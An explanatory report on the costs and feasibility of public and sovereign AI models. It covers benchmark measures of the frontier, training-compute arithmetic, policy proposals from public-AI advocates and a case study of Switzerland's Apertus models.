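# Can public and sovereign AI projects build near-frontier models?

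## What a public model is, and what a frontier model costs

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write text and code and answer questions. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of the most capable ones. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some governments have argued that universities, public bodies or state programmes should build their own models, so that a few companies do not own the technology. Several such models now exist, including Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025. South Korea pays for a national programme that aims to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. How close such projects can come to the best private models depends on what counts as close and, beyond that, mostly on how much money they have.

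A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it, and *tokens* are the words or parts of words it learns from. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of raw text. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can lose that status as newer ones surpass it.

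### Who pays, who owns, who controls

*Public AI* is AI that is openly accessible, accountable to the public and run for the common good, usually by a public or non-profit body. *Sovereign AI* is AI that a state can run and control without depending on foreign firms. Public AI is a response to worries about private power rather than foreign power, so a government that wants sovereign AI because it fears American suppliers may still be content with a domestic monopolist.

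A model's funding, ownership, control and openness can vary independently. Control here means the practical ability to run, change and maintain a model, which depends on chips, electricity and skilled staff as much as on legal ownership. Openness depends on what the developer releases to outsiders. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight* model, but its training data and code may stay secret. A *fully open* model also comes with its training code and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data.

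A model that a South Korean company builds under the national programme is sovereign but not public, because the company owns the result even though the state helps to pay for it. Apertus is public but relies on foreign chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on a public machine that uses processors from the American company Nvidia. Switzerland can keep using that machine, but it cannot replace the processors without a foreign supplier.

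*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. That capacity depends on eight layers, including data, computing capacity, energy, education and cybersecurity. Belli considers self-sufficiency in all eight impossible for most countries, so on this view sovereignty is a matter of degree.

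### Two measures of "near-frontier"

One way to measure how close a model is to the frontier is to divide its test score by the best score any model has reached. South Korea's 95% target uses this measure, and its official evaluation uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Another way is to count the months since a frontier model first reached the same level.

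These measures can disagree badly, and the reason lies in how test scores behave. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with a simple equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. Suppose two models are exactly one unit apart in α(C − D). On an easy test, the leader might score 98% and the follower 95%, which is 97% of the leader's score. On a hard test, with the same gap in capability, they might score 12% and 5%, so the follower has only 40% of the leader's score.

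A composite index does not remove the difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the non-profit institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, is based on the method of Ho and colleagues. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage of the top score has no fixed meaning. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 points, which is 79% of the top score of 159, held by GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026).

On the same scale, 95% of 159 is about 151, a shortfall of eight points. A May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight models were also eight points behind the best closed ones, on average, from January 2026 onwards, and it put the delay at four months. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and at that pace eight points take nearly seven months. The two figures cover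 different periods, and the frontier advances in jumps. The delay also depends on the task. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Anyone who claims that a model is near the frontier therefore needs to name the measure and the test. Delay is the easier of the two measures to compare across years, but it is less useful to a ministry that wants to know whether a model can do a particular job, because models from different companies have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images.

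### The cost of a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. A rule of thumb gives it for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token in training, a model does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. *Mixture of experts* models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion tokens at six operations per active parameter per token.

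Converting operations into dollars requires the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed a real run achieves, and the price of a GPU-hour (one AI chip running for one hour). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, of which pretraining achieves 15 to 35%, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 25% of peak speed, the run takes about 6.7 million GPU-hours, close to the 6 million or more that Apertus needed. At $2 an hour, it costs about $13 million, and the extremes of the assumptions give $7 million and $34 million.

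That is within reach of a university consortium. The largest known frontier run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, over 80 times as much. At the same speed and hourly price, it would cost about $1.1 billion. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 lower, in the hundreds of millions of dollars and about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The chart counts energy and the wear on hardware during the run, while the $1.1 billion estimate uses rental prices. All of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI marks its Grok 4 estimate as speculative, and its table has no compute figure for most closed models of 2026, so there may well have been larger runs than Grok 4's.

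The trend in training costs is more certain than any single estimate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. Better chips explain most of the difference, since their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year.

The rule leaves out a lot, including every run that did not become a product. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and abandon models halfway. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, they estimate 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). A public project that budgets only for the final run may therefore cover roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing it needs. A follower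 should need fewer experiments than a pioneer, because it can see what worked. MiniMax's share fits that expectation and Z.ai's, which is close to OpenAI's, does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

Post-training adds to the cost. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and chips run well below their usual efficiency while the model generates its attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In a 2024 study of frontier models, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49% of development cost to research staff, 47 to 67% to hardware and 2 to 6% to energy.

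Serving users adds to these costs, and the expense grows as more people use the model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and customers together in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A public body can leave the cost of serving users to others if it only publishes its model's weights, but not if it promises every citizen a free assistant.

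### Why large firms have the advantage

Training is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. If development costs F and serving each of n customers costs c, the average cost per customer is F/n + c. If F is $1 billion, a firm with 500 million customers has to recover $2 of development cost from each, while a firm with one million customers has to recover $1,000 from each.

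Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, trace economies of scale in AI to the high fixed cost of pretraining and the need for computing power, proprietary data and scarce talent. They add economies of scope, which arise when one model serves many products, and warn of a possible natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. The prediction mainly concerns the top of the market, and *AI monopolies*, the summary of the study by the journal *Economic Policy*, refers to extreme concentration among the most advanced models. The pressure toward concentration has raised the price of entry but has not so far left a single winner. Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading companies.

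For 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, *Fortune*, October 2026). The total, as much as $740 billion, should not be compared with the budget of a public model, because the same data centres also serve customers and supply the firms' cloud business, which rents computing to other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to uses other than frontier development.

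A single developer's computing budget is a fairer comparison, though it also includes the cost of serving models to users. Anthropic is spending almost $40 billion a year on computing at its current rate, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A public project with $400 million a year for computing would have about a hundredth of Anthropic's budget.

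### How long a fixed budget takes to catch up

Against all this works a force that helps latecomers: any given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach. Suppose the frontier spends f times as much as a public project, and the cost of training a model of given capability falls a-fold each year. After t years, today's frontier level costs 1/aᵗ of what it costs now. The project can afford it once aᵗ = f, which gives

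t = ln f / ln a

With f = 100, the wait is about 4.2 years if a is 3, and 2 years if a is 10.

So the value of a matters a great deal, and it has to be a figure for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given performance level falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and other estimates are far higher. That decline helps people who use models but gives little evidence about the cost of building one. For training, Epoch AI's best guess in a February 2026 essay is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three- to sixtyfold.

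The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year, but it holds data and model size fixed and so leaves out much of what has improved. The sixtyfold figure, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracks the least compute any developer has used to match an existing level of capability. A public project would be in a similar position.

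These are estimates of compute, and a is about money. A project that buys or rents new chips each year also gains from their falling price, so its a is the compute figure times 1.49. One that stays on the same supercomputer gets no such help. For f = 100 the waits are:

| Yearly fall in training compute | Years on the same chips | Years with new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 9.8 | 5.3 |
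| 2-fold (Epoch AI, low end) | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI, high end) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Comparing single pairs of models can make catching up look even easier. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on the ECI. Grok 4 had scored 147 less than seven months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 86 times as much training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall more than 3,000-fold in a year, which is implausible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

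Small projects may also not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements behave like this, the biggest savings go to whoever has the most chips. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the compute in a serious modern run, so they suggest that small projects are at a disadvantage but don't reliably measure its size.

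A follower can, however, narrow the gap with the frontier by copying published methods and by training on a stronger model's outputs, which developers loosely call distillation. Epoch AI judges that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but that a company with a tenth of the frontier's computing power probably cannot close the whole gap. Frontier companies can also limit distillation by keeping their best models to themselves.

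The delay grows if the frontier's spending rises g-fold a year while the project's budget stays flat. The project will match the level the frontier reaches in s years, but (ln f + s ln g) / ln a years later. With f = 100, a = 10 and g = 3.5, the recent annual growth in training costs, the delay is 2 years for today's frontier, 2.5 years for next year's and 3.1 years for the one after. A project whose budget grows as fast as the frontier's can hold its delay at ln f / ln(ag), or about 1.3 years. If it spends $100 million this year, it has to spend $350 million next year and more than $1.2 billion the year after that.

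## The case for publicly built AI, 2023 to 2026

A public project with a flat budget falls further behind the frontier each year, so the case for funding one depends on what its model is for. Most advocates since 2023 have wanted wider access to AI or better behaviour from the companies that sell it, and few of their proposals call for a frontier model.

### From a public option to a baseline

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made one of the first proposals for publicly built AI. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), they called for the US federal government to fund and direct a programme, with technical experts inside federal agencies. Small businesses, non-profits and individuals could build on its models. Schneier and Sanders put the computing cost of one competitive training run at more than $100 million, which they thought governments,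 like companies, could afford.

They also argued that building AI is within public reach because a government does not need to own the whole supply chain. The state can concentrate on the model while private firms go on making chips, running cloud data centres and selling applications. That is true of ownership, but a public lab that rents its computing still pays the market price. The same essay argues that funding start-ups to break up the AI oligopoly is self-defeating because the start-ups pay Big Tech for cloud computing. That objection also applies to a public lab in a rented data centre, though the lab could avoid the problem by training on a public supercomputer, as the builders of Apertus did.

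Costs have risen since then. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions. A large state can still afford that, but hardly any university can.

Schneier and Sanders accepted that publicly funded AI might be lower in quality and slower to improve than companies' models, but thought broad access was worth the loss. They rejected the cheaper option of having the government license private models because it would give the public no control over how companies train them.

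Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024) proposed a second purpose for public models. Federally funded models would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or exceed, much as a public health insurer might in a market of private insurers. This requires a better model than widening access does, because a mediocre model can still be useful for access, but companies can ignore a quality baseline they passed long ago.

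By 2025 the proposed baseline for companies had changed. Schneier and Sanders, in *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), say companies should have to match public AI on transparency, availability and responsiveness, but leave out price and quality. They also add state and local governments and non-profits to the list of builders, with governments offering their models free or at cost. A modest model can meet that standard, though companies have less reason to react to it. Schneier and Sanders concede that a government could use public AI to oppress its own citizens, but base their case on voters having more say over a democratic government than customers have over a company.

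### An ecosystem or a flagship

The Public AI Network, a coalition of advocates, defined public AI by three features in its white paper *Public AI* (2024). *Public access* means everyone can use essential AI capabilities free or at cost. *Public accountability* means the public has ultimate control over development. *Permanent public goods* are systems with lasting funding and protection against private capture, so that people can safely build on them. The network called this last feature "Permanently Public" until it revised the paper in October 2024.

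Some projects in the white paper would supply shared resources, such as public computing and datasets. Others would solve problems that markets neglect, for instance with a free medical adviser. The most ambitious would be public utilities that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic by offering a complete service, but in 2024 the network could not name an existing one. States, philanthropists or partnerships with companies could pay to build these systems, and usage fees or subsidies could keep them running. The paper does not specify a model size. Even the utilities could compete on affordability and trust, but they would need to be good enough for people to choose them over a private assistant.

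In September 2024, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its own plan, *Public AI: Making AI Work for Everyone, By Everyone*, by Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman. The announcement, *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), calls for a parallel ecosystem of public-interest projects and gives examples of useful work that lacks funding, such as detecting illegal mining and matching cancer patients to clinical trials. Mozilla expects private innovation to advance the frontier and public alternatives to spread the benefits. It asks developers for open models that can compete with private ones, but most of the uses it names depend more on good data and a capable specialised model than on the best general model.

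The paper counted more than $850 million of investment in public AI labs over five years, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla wants to build an AI ecosystem that serves the public good*. Anthropic now spends that much on computing in about eight days.

Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Public AI*, a white paper for Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung, that public policy must guarantee at least one fully open model with capabilities close to those of the best proprietary systems. They would supplement this "capstone model" with smaller specialised ones. A new public institution would coordinate the work, and governments would supply computing power and train staff.

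| Proposal | Who builds | Who pays | Near-frontier model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders, 2023 | A federal programme | US government | No |
| Schneier, 2024 | A federal agency | US government | Near enough to set a quality baseline |
| Schneier and Sanders, 2025 | Governments at every level, non-profits | Mainly governments | No |
| Public AI Network, 2024 | Public bodies, non-profits, partnerships | States, donors, users | Only for a full rival to private assistants |
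| Mozilla, 2024 | Many independent developers | Governments, donors | No |
| Sieker and colleagues, 2025 | Open-source developers with a public coordinator | Governments and other funders | Yes, at least one |

### How far behind can a baseline be?

Whether a public model can discipline private firms depends on what customers lose by switching to it. Suppose a completed task is worth V to a customer. The private model succeeds with probability q, the public model with probability r, and a failure costs nothing. The customer will stay with the private firm as long as

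private price ≤ public price + V(q − r)

On the easy test from the earlier example, the private model would score 98% and the public model 95%. If V is $10 and the public model is free, the private firm can charge at most $0.30 for work worth $9.80 on average. On the hard test, the scores are 12% and 5%, so the firm can charge up to $0.70 for work worth $1.20 on average, or 58% of the value. Both premiums double if a failure costs as much as a success earns. A public model that lags can therefore hold down the price of routine work, but it has much less effect on the price of the difficult work people buy frontier models to do.

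The calculation also assumes that the public model is the customer's best alternative, which it usually isn't. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier and already push prices down, as a public option is supposed to do. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), says labs recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. To lower prices further, a public model would have to be cheaper to use than the open-weight models or come out sooner, which is unlikely for a project with a hundredth of a frontier lab's budget.

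The baseline argument is weak on price as long as companies keep giving good models away. It is stronger as insurance, because those companies can stop. It is also stronger for users who will not trust a Chinese model, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In either case, the public model only needs to compete with the models still available to those users, which may be well short of the frontier.

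Publishing weights does not by itself set a price, however. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) classes AI models as impure public goods, since nobody can use one without computing power and energy. According to the Public AI Network, a public developer with no public computing has to release its weights to reach anyone, and hosting companies then profit from the model while the developer still depends on outside funding. A public price baseline requires a public service, or at least a hosting market competitive enough to keep prices near cost.

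A public model can also serve as an ethical baseline. If a public body trains a useful model on properly licensed data and documents every step, regulators can cite it when companies say this is impossible, even if the model is a year or two behind the frontier. Companies can still reply that only developers who don't compete at the frontier can follow such rules. A weak model doesn't refute that argument, but the argument becomes harder to defend as the public model gets closer to the frontier.

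### Klein's proposal and the free-market objection

Ezra Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, asked for a frontier-level model under public control in May 2026. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), which carries a summary of the column by Anthropic's model Claude, lists his other proposals, including subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and guaranteed government purchases of AI that solves public problems. Klein argues that the public will not benefit from AI without deliberate investment, and notes that successes such as protein folding depended on the Protein Data Bank, which has received public money since the 1970s. But a private company, Google DeepMind, built the best-known protein-folding system on that data. The example is a good argument for public datasets but little evidence on whether a government should build the model.

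A week later, Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, replied in the *Washington Examiner* with *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He predicts that a government model would be "obsolete before it was finished" and cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health-insurance website. He also argues that the government would have to compete with the richest companies in history for scarce chips and engineers, while legislators fought over where to put the data centres. Whoever held power, he adds, could decide which newspapers the model should trust.

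Healthcare.gov is a poor guide to what a government laboratory can do. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, criticises advocates for ignoring the Department of Energy, whose contractors run national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and have worked with the computer industry for decades. Private models also go out of date within months, and the companies train new ones. The objection that public projects are too slow is therefore about money and staff, and on those grounds it is strong. Public computing centres can run the machines, but they may not be able to hire the people who design the models, because research staff are a large part of what a frontier model costs and civil-service salaries cannot match what the companies pay.

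The best reply to concerns about political control is that a public option leaves the private ones in place. Someone who distrusts the government's model can use another. Companies also choose sources and values for their models, and they do so without asking voters. The reply is weaker if schools and agencies have to use the public model, and it would not help much if the state took over the leading labs.

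### Buying shares or taking over the labs

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give half their stock to a national wealth fund. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, and the public would share in the profits. President Trump was sympathetic to the basic idea, which alarmed the Competitive Enterprise Institute (*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, 2026).

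Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims but prefer other means. They argue that a government that owns half of a company gains when the company's share price rises, and so has a reason to weaken regulation and suppress competitors. They point to Norway, whose wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but, in their view, has not made them greener. They would instead raise revenue through a tax on data centres' energy use or on AI output, and separately use a public option to influence how companies behave.

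Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits. A treasury that relies on taxing data centres' energy use also gains when the industry grows, so the tax still creates a conflict of interest, though a milder one because the revenue does not depend on any company's profits. Neither the tax nor the senator's share plan would produce a new model. The share plan would give the public a half stake in the existing frontier labs, whose current staff would continue to build the same models.

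Nathan Sanders and Schneier said in their June essay that a public option was not meant to seize corporate AI, but two months later they described circumstances in which the state should do so. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the companies' business is weak because frontier models are expensive, lose their value within months and resemble one another, while competitors a few months behind give theirs away. Schneier and Sanders propose that if investors conclude the companies will never be profitable, the government should turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories under Congress. Their computing would become a utility with local or regional owners and strictly regulated fees. Investors would get no bailout, and the best-paid researchers would have to accept civil-service pay or leave.

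A takeover would answer part of the cost argument. It would give the state trained models, experienced staff and hundreds of millions of users, none of which a new public lab has. With that many users, the public side would benefit from the economies of scale that usually favour private companies. After a market collapse, the state might pay far less for all this than it cost to create.

After a takeover, the state would still have to pay to stay at the frontier, and according to the essay, that cost would have ruined the companies. The models it acquired would lose their value within months, so it would soon have to train new ones. Computing for the two companies costs about $90 billion a year, nearly half of the $200 billion federal research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders cite. Customers' payments would cover some of that cost, but if they covered all of it, investors would have had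 no reason to reject the companies.

Schneier and Sanders propose saving money by ending the duplicate training runs of rival labs and limiting training to what the public benefit justifies. If Google and the Chinese developers carried on as before, a lab under those limits would fall behind them, and its best researchers could leave for better pay. If the whole industry collapsed, both problems would shrink, because the frontier would advance more slowly and few rivals could outbid the state for researchers. The plan therefore suits a general crash much better than the failure of one or two firms. Even then, someone else might buy the failed companies' assets, as a reader of Schneier's blog objected. A buyer who paid little might run them at a profit, and the case for public ownership would then have to rest on the value of public control rather than the need for a rescue.

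In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a crash. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. The state would be acting while the companies are still thriving, so it could not count on a low price. When OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, there was talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

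## Switzerland's Apertus, 2025 to 2026

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) to train Apertus, Latin for "open", from scratch on Alps, a public scientific supercomputer. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained each model on 15 trillion tokens of text in about 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English.

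The team followed stricter data rules than most companies do. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team identified websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay out by January 2025 and removed their text from data collected since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. To stop the models from reciting their sources, the team also left 2% of the tokens out of the training signal. This worked on books the team planted in the data up to 128 times. It failed on some famous texts, such as Shakespeare and the Bible, because the web holds many slightly different copies, and the models could learn the tokens left out of one copy from another.

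The team also published a charter of 11 principles for the models' behaviour and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. On average, 97% of those with an opinion agreed that a chatbot should follow each principle. Few people would object to a principle like "preventing harm", so the survey is weak evidence of the public control that the Public AI Network asks for.

### The price of the training run

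The compute rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more, probably because the rule leaves out some of the arithmetic. At full scale, each GPU processed 723 tokens a second, so the run needed

15 × 10¹² ÷ (723 × 3,600) ≈ 5.8 million GPU-hours

Training reportedly took about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding time lost to failures and slow early runs. Each chip reached about 33% of its peak speed, close to the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. The Swiss engineers therefore used the hardware about as efficiently as a company would expect to.

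At Denain and Wu's rental rates of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, 6 million GPU-hours cost $9 million to $18 million. A similar project should budget more, since Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $13 million to $27 million at the same rates. Neither range includes the 8B model, the experiments before the main run, data preparation, post-training or the salaries of about 100 contributors.

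Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public compute estimate, used about 74 times as much compute as Apertus's. Alps has 10,752 GPUs of the type that trained Apertus. If all 10,752 ran without a break, and each ran as fast as the GPUs in the Apertus run, a run as large as Grok 4's would take about four and a half years.

### Training on a shared machine

Alps also serves weather forecasters, climate scientists and other researchers. Coles and colleagues had to make it reliable enough for a single job that occupied thousands of chips for months, and storage was a major problem. The training text filled 63 terabytes, and thousands of processes read it at once from disks shared with other projects, so training speed varied with how heavily those projects used the disks. The engineers moved the text to solid-state drives and kept the large periodic backups of the model on ordinary disks,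 which made the speed much steadier.

Work on Apertus also affected the centre's other users. Converting the text into tokens slowed the file system for everyone. Checking websites' crawling rules produced so much traffic that internet providers' systems flagged it as a possible attack. A block on the centre's addresses would have cut other projects off from services they needed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the risk returned when the team collected images for the next version.

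Some faults were in the system software. A bug in the Linux kernel crashed machines during long runs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel approved for Alps still contained it, so the engineers built a workaround into Nvidia's driver. A feature of the driver also made performance unpredictable until the engineers switched it off. During later reinforcement learning, programs on the same node sometimes chose the same network port. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% in a small job but about 78% on 256 nodes.

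The GPUs also have to exchange results constantly, and network congestion was delaying small control messages. The engineers fixed this with the manufacturers' help and merged many small exchanges into fewer large ones. In the end, 4,096 GPUs worked about 102 times as fast as 32 GPUs. Perfect scaling would have made them 128 times as fast, so the efficiency was 80%.

A price per GPU-hour leaves out most of this labour. Part of the expertise came from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps, so Switzerland relied on foreign firms for more than chips. The team also had to work around competition from other research and a storm that interrupted the lake-water cooling. But sharing the system let CSCS move machines from other users to Apertus when a deadline approached. Many of the fixes will carry over to later runs, which should need less of this work.

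### Why the larger model trails Llama

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters as the larger Apertus model, and Meta also trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Training compute is therefore roughly equal and cannot explain much of the difference between them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested both models, and their 8B counterparts, before post-training (scores in per cent):

| Test | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
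|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language, average of six tests | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Factual knowledge, average of seven tests | 56.9 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| MMLU, exam questions in English | 61.6 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 75.9 |
| Global-MMLU, similar questions in 15 languages | 55.3 | 52.1 | 58.2 | 69.8 |
| SwitzerlandQA, questions about Switzerland | 62.1 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

The larger Apertus model is level with its Llama counterpart on general language but almost eight points behind on factual knowledge. It does worse even on questions about Switzerland. But the smaller Apertus model beats its Llama counterpart on the factual average and trails it by less than two points on MMLU.

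This makes it hard to attribute most of the gap to the data rules, because both Apertus models followed the same rules and used nearly the same mix of languages. Missing text may affect a larger model more, since it has room to store more facts. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect a problem in the 70B training run. They set its peak learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, to about a tenth of the 8B model's. Lowering the rate near the end of training usually brings a clear improvement, but it did not for the 70B model. They think the peak was too low, and they had no time to test other values at full scale. Such experiments take up much of a company's computing budget, so saving on research may have hurt Apertus's performance more than respecting opt-outs did.

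The language mix probably explains some of the English gap. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* cites estimates that only about 10% of the data used to train current models is non-English. On those figures, Apertus was trained on about a third less English than a typical model with the same token count. But if the team had only traded English for other languages, Apertus 70B should lead on Global-MMLU, and it is almost 12 points behind. It does translate between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, better than Llama 3.3 70B.

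After post-training, the gap is wider and lies in different skills. The next table compares Apertus with Llama 3.3 70B, a later Meta release, and with OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit:

| Average score after post-training | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 |
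| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 |
| Tests held back during development | 51.4 | 58.3 | 65.8 |

OLMo 2 has less than half as many parameters as Apertus but beats it on everything except cultural knowledge. Full openness alone therefore does not explain Apertus's weakness, although OLMo's developers did not adopt the same data rules or target as many languages.

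The Swiss team also removed post-training data whose licences were too restrictive, which could have weakened the model. When they tested this filter on an unfinished 8B model, its average across 13 benchmark scores fell by about 6%. Two versions of MMLU accounted for the entire fall, while mathematics and coding scores rose slightly. The filter is therefore a poor explanation for a 20-point gap in coding and mathematics. However, the experiment compared only filtered and unfiltered public datasets, so it cannot show what a company's private data is worth.

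A better explanation is that version 1.0 skipped reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the models they compared had received this training, which is known to improve mathematics and coding. Lighter post-training probably caused most of the gap in those skills, and the settings of the 70B run may have caused much of the gap in knowledge. The measured performance loss from data compliance is smaller than either, though nobody has measured it at 70B scale.

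### Version 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They continued training the existing models, using 2 trillion more tokens for the 70B model and 4 trillion for the 8B. By the compute rule, the 70B model's extra pretraining took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly an eighth as much as the original run. Images and sound made up about 45% of the new training data for the 70B model.

Xu and colleagues added these with little change to the training software. A separate program turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes, so a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes 1,024 tokens, which the model reads much like words. Training on this mixture ran about as fast as training on text alone. The context window, the amount of material the model can consider at once, grew fourfold to 262,144 tokens.

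Version 1.5 also added the missing reinforcement learning and an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering, which raises the 8B model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Both models improved on nearly every benchmark. These results fit the view that post-training was holding Apertus back, but the team changed too much at once to separate the causes. The 8B model leads fully open models of its class on knowledge and cultural tests, and it beats both those and the open-weight models in the comparison at following instructions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail open-weight ones.

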